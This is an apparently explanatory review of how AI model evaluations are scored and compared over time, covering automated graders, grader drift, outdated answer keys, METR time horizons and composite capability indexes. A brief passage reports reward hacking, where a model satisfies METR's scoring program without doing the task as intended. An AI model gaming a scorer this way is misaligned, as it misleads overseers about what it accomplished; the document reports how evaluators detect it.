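The limit doesn't apply to the worked example, where the grader agrees with experts on 82% of answers and the model passes 60%. The grader makes 0.45 times as many mistakes as the model, so the general limit is 4.4. The actual gain is 1.56, and it could not exceed 1.65 even with unlimited automated grades. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference rarely gained more than 50%.

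The models in these tests are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on how good models are in absolute terms. Better graders raise the gain only if they improve relative to the models they grade.

### Accepting some bias, or ignoring some grades

Several methods from 2026 try to estimate the score more accurately from the same expert grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. It looks for the pass rate and error rates that best explain the expert and automated grades together, but keeps each error rate within a range that is plausible given the expert grades. In the worked example, the specificity of 0.625 comes from only 80 bad answers, so the range would be roughly 0.56 to 0.68.

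The range can be wrong, which introduces some bias, but it keeps the estimate from being implausible when expert grades are scarce. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than with other methods without strata, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. When they also divided the answers by the grader's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower, which makes a typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest with very few expert grades.

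Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, use the grader only where it helps. Suppose a grader's scores are positively correlated with the experts' scores on factual questions but negatively correlated with them on creative writing. Over all the answers, these patterns can cancel out, making both the correlation and the tuned weight zero. A team would still benefit from using the grader only on factual questions. The estimate remains unbiased if the team applies the same filter to the large set and the expert sample.

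In their simplest example, the tuned weight provides no benefit, while filtering removes up to 16% of the variance. They also tested the method on real data from a language model evaluation and report that it substantially reduced the need for expensive labels.

A team without expert grades might instead correct for a known bias in the automated grader, for instance by penalising long answers. But if people also prefer longer answers, the penalty removes a preference that the grader should share. The team needs human grades to tell whether a preference is a fault in the grader or part of what people want.

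### Comparing and ranking several models

Most evaluations are meant to show which model is better, but uncorrected automated grades can badly misrank models. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with two-choice questions, where a grader's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose every tested model correctly answers all the questions the grader does, and some models answer more correctly than others. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the grader and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. On MMLU, GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly distorted the ranking among Claude Sonnet and its artificially improved versions.

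To compare two models with expert grades, a team can have both answer the same questions and apply the tuned correction to the difference between their scores. Gao and colleagues found that this paired design generally needed fewer human grades on six years' worth of WMT-style translation data than giving the two systems different passages. They also show which metric to choose. With plenty of automated scores, the share of human grades that a metric saves is roughly

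saving = (correlation between the human and automated score differences)²

A metric with a saving of 0.4 gives the same precision with 40% fewer human grades. Metrics can be ranked by their average saving over all pairs of systems.

The best metric by this measure may differ from the one that correlates best with human scores. Both people and metrics tend to give lower scores to translations of difficult passages, which raises the correlation between them. Taking the difference between the scores of two translations of the same passage largely removes this shared effect, leaving only the metric's ability to tell the two systems apart. Gao and colleagues found that their measure separated good metrics from bad ones more clearly, and ranked metrics more consistently, than existing measures did.

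Another problem is that public leaderboards don't choose comparisons evenly. They may show new models more often to rank them quickly, or closely ranked models more often to determine their order. Even so, the rankings can remain very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena's maths ranking from October 2026, in which the top model's true rank could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29.

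If an analyst doesn't correct for how often the platform shows each pair of models, the pairs it shows more often count for more. A single score per model cannot represent some patterns of preferences, such as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In such cases the ranking can depend on how often the platform shows each pair, no matter how many votes it collects.

Sargent and colleagues divide each vote by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. A vote counts twice if its pair had a 1 in 2 chance of being chosen, and fifty times if the chance was 1 in 50. Such large weights make the estimate unstable, so the method adds a model grader's predictions for prompts without votes and tunes the influence of those predictions separately for each pair.

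With a better grader, the platform needs fewer random comparisons and can more strongly favour comparisons that are cheap to run. In simulations, this reduced costs by up to 53% with no loss of precision. But Sargent and colleagues also prove that the platform must always choose some comparisons at random unless the grader is perfect.

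## Comparing model versions when the grader or the test changes

A rise from 62 to 68 points between two versions of a model has four possible causes. The model may have improved, or the grader may have become more lenient. Someone may have repaired or replaced part of the test, as has happened with SWE-Bench Pro. The settings may also differ, such as the prompt, the tools or how much the model reasons before answering. Settings alone can matter as much as a new version. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's HealthBench scores for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which rise from 53.0% at low reasoning effort to 57.6% at high.

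### Regrading stored answers

Suppose version A scored 62 under the old grader and version B scores 68 under the new one. If the team kept A's answers, it can run the new grader on them. If they now score 66, the change of grader accounts for 4 of the 6 points, and the change of model accounts for only 2.

If the old grader is still available, the team can also run it on B's answers:

| | Old grader | New grader |
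| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 62 | 66 |
| Version B | 65 | 68 |

B leads by 3 points under the old grader and by 2 under the new one. Both comparisons are fair, and both show that B is slightly better. If the two graders had ranked the versions differently, the team would have needed to know which grader was more reliable.

An anchor set can show which grader is closer to expert judgement. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) defines an anchor set as a fixed collection of items whose human labels never change. The current grader scores these items again at regular intervals. Suppose experts gave 200 anchor answers an average of 70 points, while the old grader gives them an average of 65 and the new one 69. The new grader is closer to the experts, so the old grader's score of 62 for model version A was probably too low.

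The team should allow for chance here too. If the differences between the grader's and the experts' scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 200 answers has a standard error of 20 / √200, or about 1.4 points. Matching the experts' average is not enough, because a grader that gave every answer 70 points would match an expert average of 70. The team also needs to check whether the grader and the experts agree on individual answers and rank them similarly.

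Anchor sets become less useful as models improve. The Center for AI Safety's automated grader, for example, matched human judges on older models but was far too lenient with newer ones. A team can keep the original anchor answers for continuity and add expert-graded answers from each new model.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

Companies that monitor a chatbot every day face the same problem when its average score falls, because either the chatbot or the grader may have changed. The anchor answers are already written, so a change in the chatbot cannot affect them. If the grader's scores for them move away from the human labels, the grader has changed.

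Li's method raises one alarm when the product's scores fall and another when the anchor scores move. It attributes the problem to the grader if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the product alarm within a set number of items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified a grader change in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the product's scores. With a limit of 300 items, the method still gave the right cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

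The team needs to rescore the anchors often enough for their alarm to go off in time. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the grader, so the team has to deal with the grader before it can tell whether the product also got worse.

Li also tested the common practice of rerunning a significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because every rerun adds another chance of error. Li's method keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often the team checks.

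### The same papers under newer graders

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured grader drift, a change in scores caused by a change in the grader and not in the answers. In November 2026, successive versions of several models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions. They rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. Guo compared an earlier and a later version from two developers on randomly chosen papers:

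| Earlier and later version | Papers | Accepted by the earlier version | Accepted by the later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% |

No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Random variation cannot explain this, because repeating the reviews with the same version changed the verdict on at most five of 24 papers.

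The later versions were not clearly right. In a separate sample of 24 papers, human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was closer to the human rate, but it was too strict, whereas Opus 4.6 was too lenient. When both were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted even more and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%.

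The model versions agreed more on rankings than on acceptance decisions. Each model also estimated where a paper stood among all submissions, and on 57 papers the two Opus versions' estimates correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at about 0.9. A conference could therefore set a separate cutoff for each version, for instance by accepting its top 30%. Separate cutoffs raised the two Opus versions' agreement from 32 to about 46 of 56 papers, but did not clearly improve their agreement with human reviewers.

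Two model versions can have the same acceptance rate but rank papers differently. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna accepted the same share of the 24 papers, but their rankings of those papers correlated at only 0.10.

To find out where the drift came from, Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's criticisms. Replacing the earlier version's criticisms with the later version's lowered acceptance by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Much of the drift therefore comes from the criticisms the models write before they choose a score. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so most of the additional criticism seems to be accurate. Reviewers still have to decide how much each weakness matters. ICLR announces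 its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered tests of how well the models' rankings predict them.

### Newer graders are not always stricter

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by about the same amount on the anchor set, but the anchor set alone exaggerated the change. On a broader set of proposals, the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

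Both new versions were much better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The old Qwen had scored sound proposals too low, and the old Gemma had scored flawed ones too high. A team therefore cannot tell from the direction of a shift whether a grader has improved, unless it knows which answers are good. Giving both versions of a model the same background facts barely reduced the gap between them, so differences in knowledge do not seem to be the main cause of the gap.

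The third model, Mistral Small 3.2, failed in a different way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote specific comments on each one. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores. The model's scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones, so a grader that fails on one task can work on another.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change, and estimate that about 200 gradings of anchor answers are enough to tell which has occurred:

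| What changes | Example | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The level of the scores | Every answer gets 4 more points | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| The order of the answers | Some answers overtake others | Regrade the old answers |
| The spread of the scores | Nearly every answer gets the same score | Do not use the new grader for this task |

In practice, a change can affect both the level of the scores and which proposals rank highest. Qwen's scores mainly shifted in level, but 37% of the proposals in its top 30% still changed, some of them probably because of random variation. Converting the scores could correct the average without returning the original proposals to the top 30%.

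### Why the MeditronFO team rejects published scores

A team that uses a different grader from the one behind published scores faces the same problem, even if neither grader has changed. MeditronFO is a method for building medical models with openly available data and code, developed at EPFL in Switzerland. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded its models on HealthBench with Gemma 4 31B, whereas OpenAI uses GPT-4.1. To see how much this mattered, they tested gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published scores:

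| Grader | All conversations | 1,000 hard conversations | Shared criteria only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, as reported by OpenAI | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

OpenAI's scores come from a separate run of the model, but Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by 9.4 points overall. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the whole benchmark and 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria. Subtracting a constant from Gemma's scores would therefore correct the first and make the second worse. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues decline to compare their results with published ones, and compare models only under the same grader.

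Gemma's macro F1 against physicians was 0.698, close to the 0.672 for the physicians themselves and about 0.71 for GPT-4.1 in earlier tests. But this check covers only the shared criteria, a small part of HealthBench, so two graders can both pass it and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

### Correct judgements that a newer grader loses

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, compared individual grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with human grades. The models graded how well passages answered search queries on a scale from 0 to 3, and the prompts stayed the same across versions. Newer versions were not consistently better. With a rubric-based prompt, for example, the share of Qwen's grades that exactly matched the human grades on one dataset fell from 48% to 15% with one new version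 and rose to 56% with the next.

The team counted a regression whenever an older version matched the human grade and a newer one did not. With a simple prompt, the regression rate ranged from 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 28.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often overall than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the judgements wrong that version 3.1 had got right.

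The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although the paper describes it as a share of GPT-4o mini's correct ones. Exact matches fell by 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, whereas losing 28% of the correct judgements would have lowered the rate by only 16 points. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o mini had got right, and it corrected errors amounting to about 7% of all judgements.

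A rubric did not reliably prevent regressions. It reduced the regression rate for the GPT change from 28.0% to 11.5%, but raised it from 4.8% to 11.5% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash.

Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the causes of the regressions in its own model family, and checked 50 of the classifications themselves. The most common cause with the simple prompt was giving too much weight to one detail (31%), while with the rubric it was rejecting slightly relevant passages (33%). In another 18% of the rubric cases, the newer version reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. A team could look for such contradictions without knowing the human grade.

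### The disputed change in GPT-4o

Drift is hardest to establish when a grader changes but keeps the same name. Liu (2026) reports a possible case in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. An AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The agent then used the winning approaches more often. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the agent's choices on visual tasks, with 0 meaning no effect. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May 2026, but the same experiment in June gave 0 in all eight runs.

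Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated GPT-4o. But the experiment used a date-stamped version of the model, which is supposed to stay fixed, and reached it through an intermediary called api2d. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, the strong effect returned, at 0.99. Api2d may have sent the June requests to a different model, or a technical fault may have kept the agent from learning. A fault seems especially plausible because random choices would rarely give exactly 0 eight times. The case shows that results can change under the same model name, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the model.

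### When the model itself gets worse

A falling score can also reflect a real decline in the model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) audited three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used five benchmarks covering truthfulness, bias and safety, with the same 200 questions per benchmark and fixed answers, so no model grader could drift. Each family had two steps between generations, which gave 40 transitions across the five benchmarks.

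The average change, up or down, was 8.0 percentage points. The team estimated that chance alone would have produced about 2.2 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 transitions, but six of those declines were no larger than 2 points, so chance could easily account for them. Qwen's score for truthfulness dropped from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations, while Gemma's score on a bias benchmark rose from 30.3% to 65.0%.

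Fan and colleagues claim only that a score applies only to the version tested, and that each substantially new release needs its own test. They do not claim to know why the scores changed, because successive generations differed in training data, methods and sometimes size. They do not extend the result to closed models, to models with more than 12 billion parameters, or to the standard forms of the four benchmarks they modified. They do not recommend retesting after a fixed number of months, because they compared generations rather than dates.

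A new model version can have a higher average score and still lose abilities that some users rely on. If an old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 750, the new version may have corrected 120 wrong answers and introduced 70 new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these new errors negative flips. In one of its examples, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated a weekly income of $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes, as if the teacher worked on only one weekday.

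Sheng and Lu looked for signs that could predict such errors when the correct answer isn't known. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code. No sign worked everywhere, so a team that depends on particular tasks should run both versions on them before switching.

### Outdated answer keys

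A fixed answer key can become wrong when the world changes. The SelfAware benchmark, released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for this problem in five factual benchmarks. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and compared the keys with current answers found by an automated web search. Of these time-sensitive questions, the share with outdated answers as of July 2025 ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. In a manual check of 105 cases, the search's answers matched the evidence 89.5% of the time, so search errors could account for up to about ten points of each figure.

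Old answer keys can put newer models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, lost credit for an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 9% to 15% for Llama 2 7B, from 2023. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of them time-sensitive, and the key wrongly rejects 10% of the old model's answers to these and 20% of the new model's. The new model loses credit on 40 questions and the old one on 20, which lowers the new model's score relative to the old one's by 2 percentage points.

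Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, which may also be outdated. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B matched current facts slightly more often than it matched the answer key. When given the passages, it matched the key 12 percentage points more often than it matched current facts. A model should follow the passage on a reading test, although Jiang and colleagues treat this result as further harm from ageing. For questions without a passage, adding a date, such as "in May 2023", keeps the original answer correct. Updating the key instead changes the test, so the team needs to regrade any answers it graded with the old key.

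### A procedure for changing the grader

These results support the following procedure for a team that wants to compare model versions over several years:

1. **Fix the grader.** Record its exact version, prompt and settings with every score. An open model stored on the team's own computers cannot change silently. For a model behind an online service, the team should rescore the anchor set regularly, even if the version name stays the same.
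2. **Keep every answer and verdict.** Fan and colleagues stored only the totals for each test, so nobody can use their data to find out which answers got worse. Stored answers also let a team apply a new grader or a corrected key to models that are no longer available.
3. **Run both graders for a while.** The overlap has to begin before the provider withdraws the old grader, and should include answers from old and new models. Regrading only the old answers would miss a grader that is unusually generous to the new model.
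4. **Check the anchors before switching.** If the new grader gives nearly every answer the same score, the team should keep the old one. If the order has changed, it should regrade all the stored answers. Converting old scores is safe only if the order has stayed much the same on ordinary answers as well as on the anchors.
5. **Pay for new expert grades at each change.** Experts should grade a random sample of the newest model's answers without seeing either grader's scores, and check whether the answer key is still correct. If the new grader is further from the experts than the old one, a higher benchmark score is no reason to adopt it.

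## Public measures that follow AI models over years

Even with a fixed grader, a benchmark stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that leading models score too high for it to distinguish between them. GDPval is nearing saturation, while the Remote Labor Index still has room for higher scores. To track progress over many years, evaluators have to keep adding harder tasks and put old and new results on one scale. METR's scale is the time humans need to complete a task, while composite indexes combine many benchmarks into a single score.

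### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, it is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

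METR fits a logistic curve to these results. It can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)<sup>b</sup>

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 2 hours and b = 1, the curve gives:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
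| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In practice, METR finds the h and b that best fit the observed successes and failures, and reports h. It also reports the 80% horizon, which is 30 minutes in this example. A 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

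The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of solving every 2-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

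A model's repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

### Where human judgement enters

Software scores the tasks, but their lengths are based on how long people take. Each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project. A 2-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and someone who already worked on the project might need much less time.

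A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and METR staff flag possible cases, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

Errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks affect the time horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged.

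An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Adding longer tasks

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons, published in March 2025, took people 8 hours or less. Version 1.1, from January 2026, had more tasks. METR didn't rerun its oldest models on them, so to check the long-run trend it joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new estimates for later models. METR (2026) found that horizons in the joined series doubled every 196 days, the same as in the original series.

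The new version was soon nearly saturated too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for them were guesses. With so little data on long tasks, the estimates also depend more on details of the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

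On 20 November 2026, METR published results on harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

The new figure of 27 hours is lower than the earlier estimate would predict. METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, and at the new rate of growth that would have doubled two and a half times, to about 68 hours. The new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length, or the true figure for Opus 4.6 may have been near the bottom of its wide interval. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The rate of growth is therefore probably more reliable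 than the 27-hour figure.

### Work that people have to score

METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR staff scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

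Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated their work "clearly below the bar", then a year later rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". But nobody can say how fast they are improving, because there are few such tasks and a "borderline" rating can't be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The results on checkable tasks and on judgement tasks are compatible. Developers have improved models greatly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when software can check the answer. Tasks that software can check are also easy to include in automated benchmarks. Time horizons therefore mainly reflect the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do, and they probably overstate progress on other work. A model with a 27-hour horizon may be able to build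 and run a complicated experiment but judge poorly which experiments are worth running.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tried to use companies' internal data to measure the gap between METR's chart and real work. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. Both gaps are much larger than the roughly sevenfold gap between test results and maintainers' judgements of Claude Sonnet 4.5's code.

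### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 older tasks to test whether the two rises are equally large steps for a model.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could flatten or steepen but never fall, and used the same curve for every model. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to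 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend was real, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing tasks. The flexible curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same results.

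The re-analysis does not contradict the exponential growth in horizons, but it raises a problem for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the range of the old suite. If difficulty is flat between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could triple a model's horizon. A straight-line fit would not show this, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

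### METR's replies to its critics

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too clean and points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messiest half. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. METR also says that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

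METR defends the trend by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, even though the horizons themselves were very different. This supports the trend only in fields where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where human time and model success were only weakly related, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases, the success curve is almost flat, so the point where it crosses 50% means little.

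Even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, a model's time horizon depends on whose solving times are used to calculate it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of problems that people solve by programming. It found the horizons useful for ranking models, but described them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline and the type of task.

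### How composite indexes link old and new tests

Composite indexes can include benchmarks that have no human completion times. Some of these indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. Examiners find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers, which lets them compare people who answered different questions.

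The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, treats each benchmark like one exam question and uses the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and three models have these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early model | 50% | Not taken |
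| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| Recent model | Not taken | 50% |

A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty. The middle model's scores put it 2 points above the old test and 2 points below the new one, so the new test is 4 points harder. The recent model is therefore 4 points ahead of the early one, although the two models never took the same test.

That conclusion depends entirely on the middle model. If the new test has 50 questions, the model should get about 6 right, but it could easily get 3 or 10 by chance. The recent model's lead would then be 4.8 or 3.4 points, and every other model that took only the new test would shift by the same amount. With more models in the middle, these chance errors would tend to cancel out. But if developers had trained all of those models on the kind of problem in the new test, the index would still underestimate the test's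 difficulty.

Models in the Epoch index have fairly few benchmarks in common. Gregory Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, and finds that the typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

The index's overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. High scores don't guarantee useful work. The six models that Hong found below Epoch AI's standard for employees included the index's top two.

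### An index that replaces its tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in version 5.0, divided into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each category counts for a quarter of the index. Some tests are scored with test suites, and others by a model using a rubric or an answer key.

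The page also lists 14 legacy evaluations, including MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest) and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). Several have successors in the current index. For example, FrontierCode 2.0 replaced version 1.1, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1.

Replacing a test changes the average even if the models stay the same. A model that scores 90 and 70 on two equally weighted tests has an average of 80. If the company replaces the easier test with one on which the model scores 40, the average falls to 55. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable unless the company runs the older models on the new tests, which it can't do once a developer has withdrawn those models. Item response theory can handle the missing scores, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve.

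### Whether AI capability has a unit

An index can show that AI is improving twice as fast as before only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. This matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will reach that threshold when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR investigation put recent progress at Anthropic at about twice the earlier rate on the Epoch index, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

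Lewis argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, each degree is the same increase in temperature. A test score can show that one model is better than another, but a rise from 40% to 50% may take much more or much less improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%.

Lewis argues that the size of a point on the Epoch index comes from the assumed curve. If each benchmark could have a curve of a different shape, the data would establish little more than the order of the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are especially good at. Lewis thinks these differences could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another test,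 WeirdML, but had too little early data to be sure.

Lewis objects that time horizons give absurd results when progress is measured in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. By that measure, the single update added about 7 hours, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a steady improvement in a model would appear as exponential growth in its horizon. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to passing roughly another 6% of the tasks.

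Nguyen and Fithian estimate each model's ability directly instead of converting it into minutes. A given increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. If the odds triple, a model's chance of success rises from 25% to 50% on a hard task and from 75% to 90% on an easier one. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Each doubling on METR's chart therefore multiplies the odds of success by roughly the same factor, even though the horizons in minutes are less accurate.

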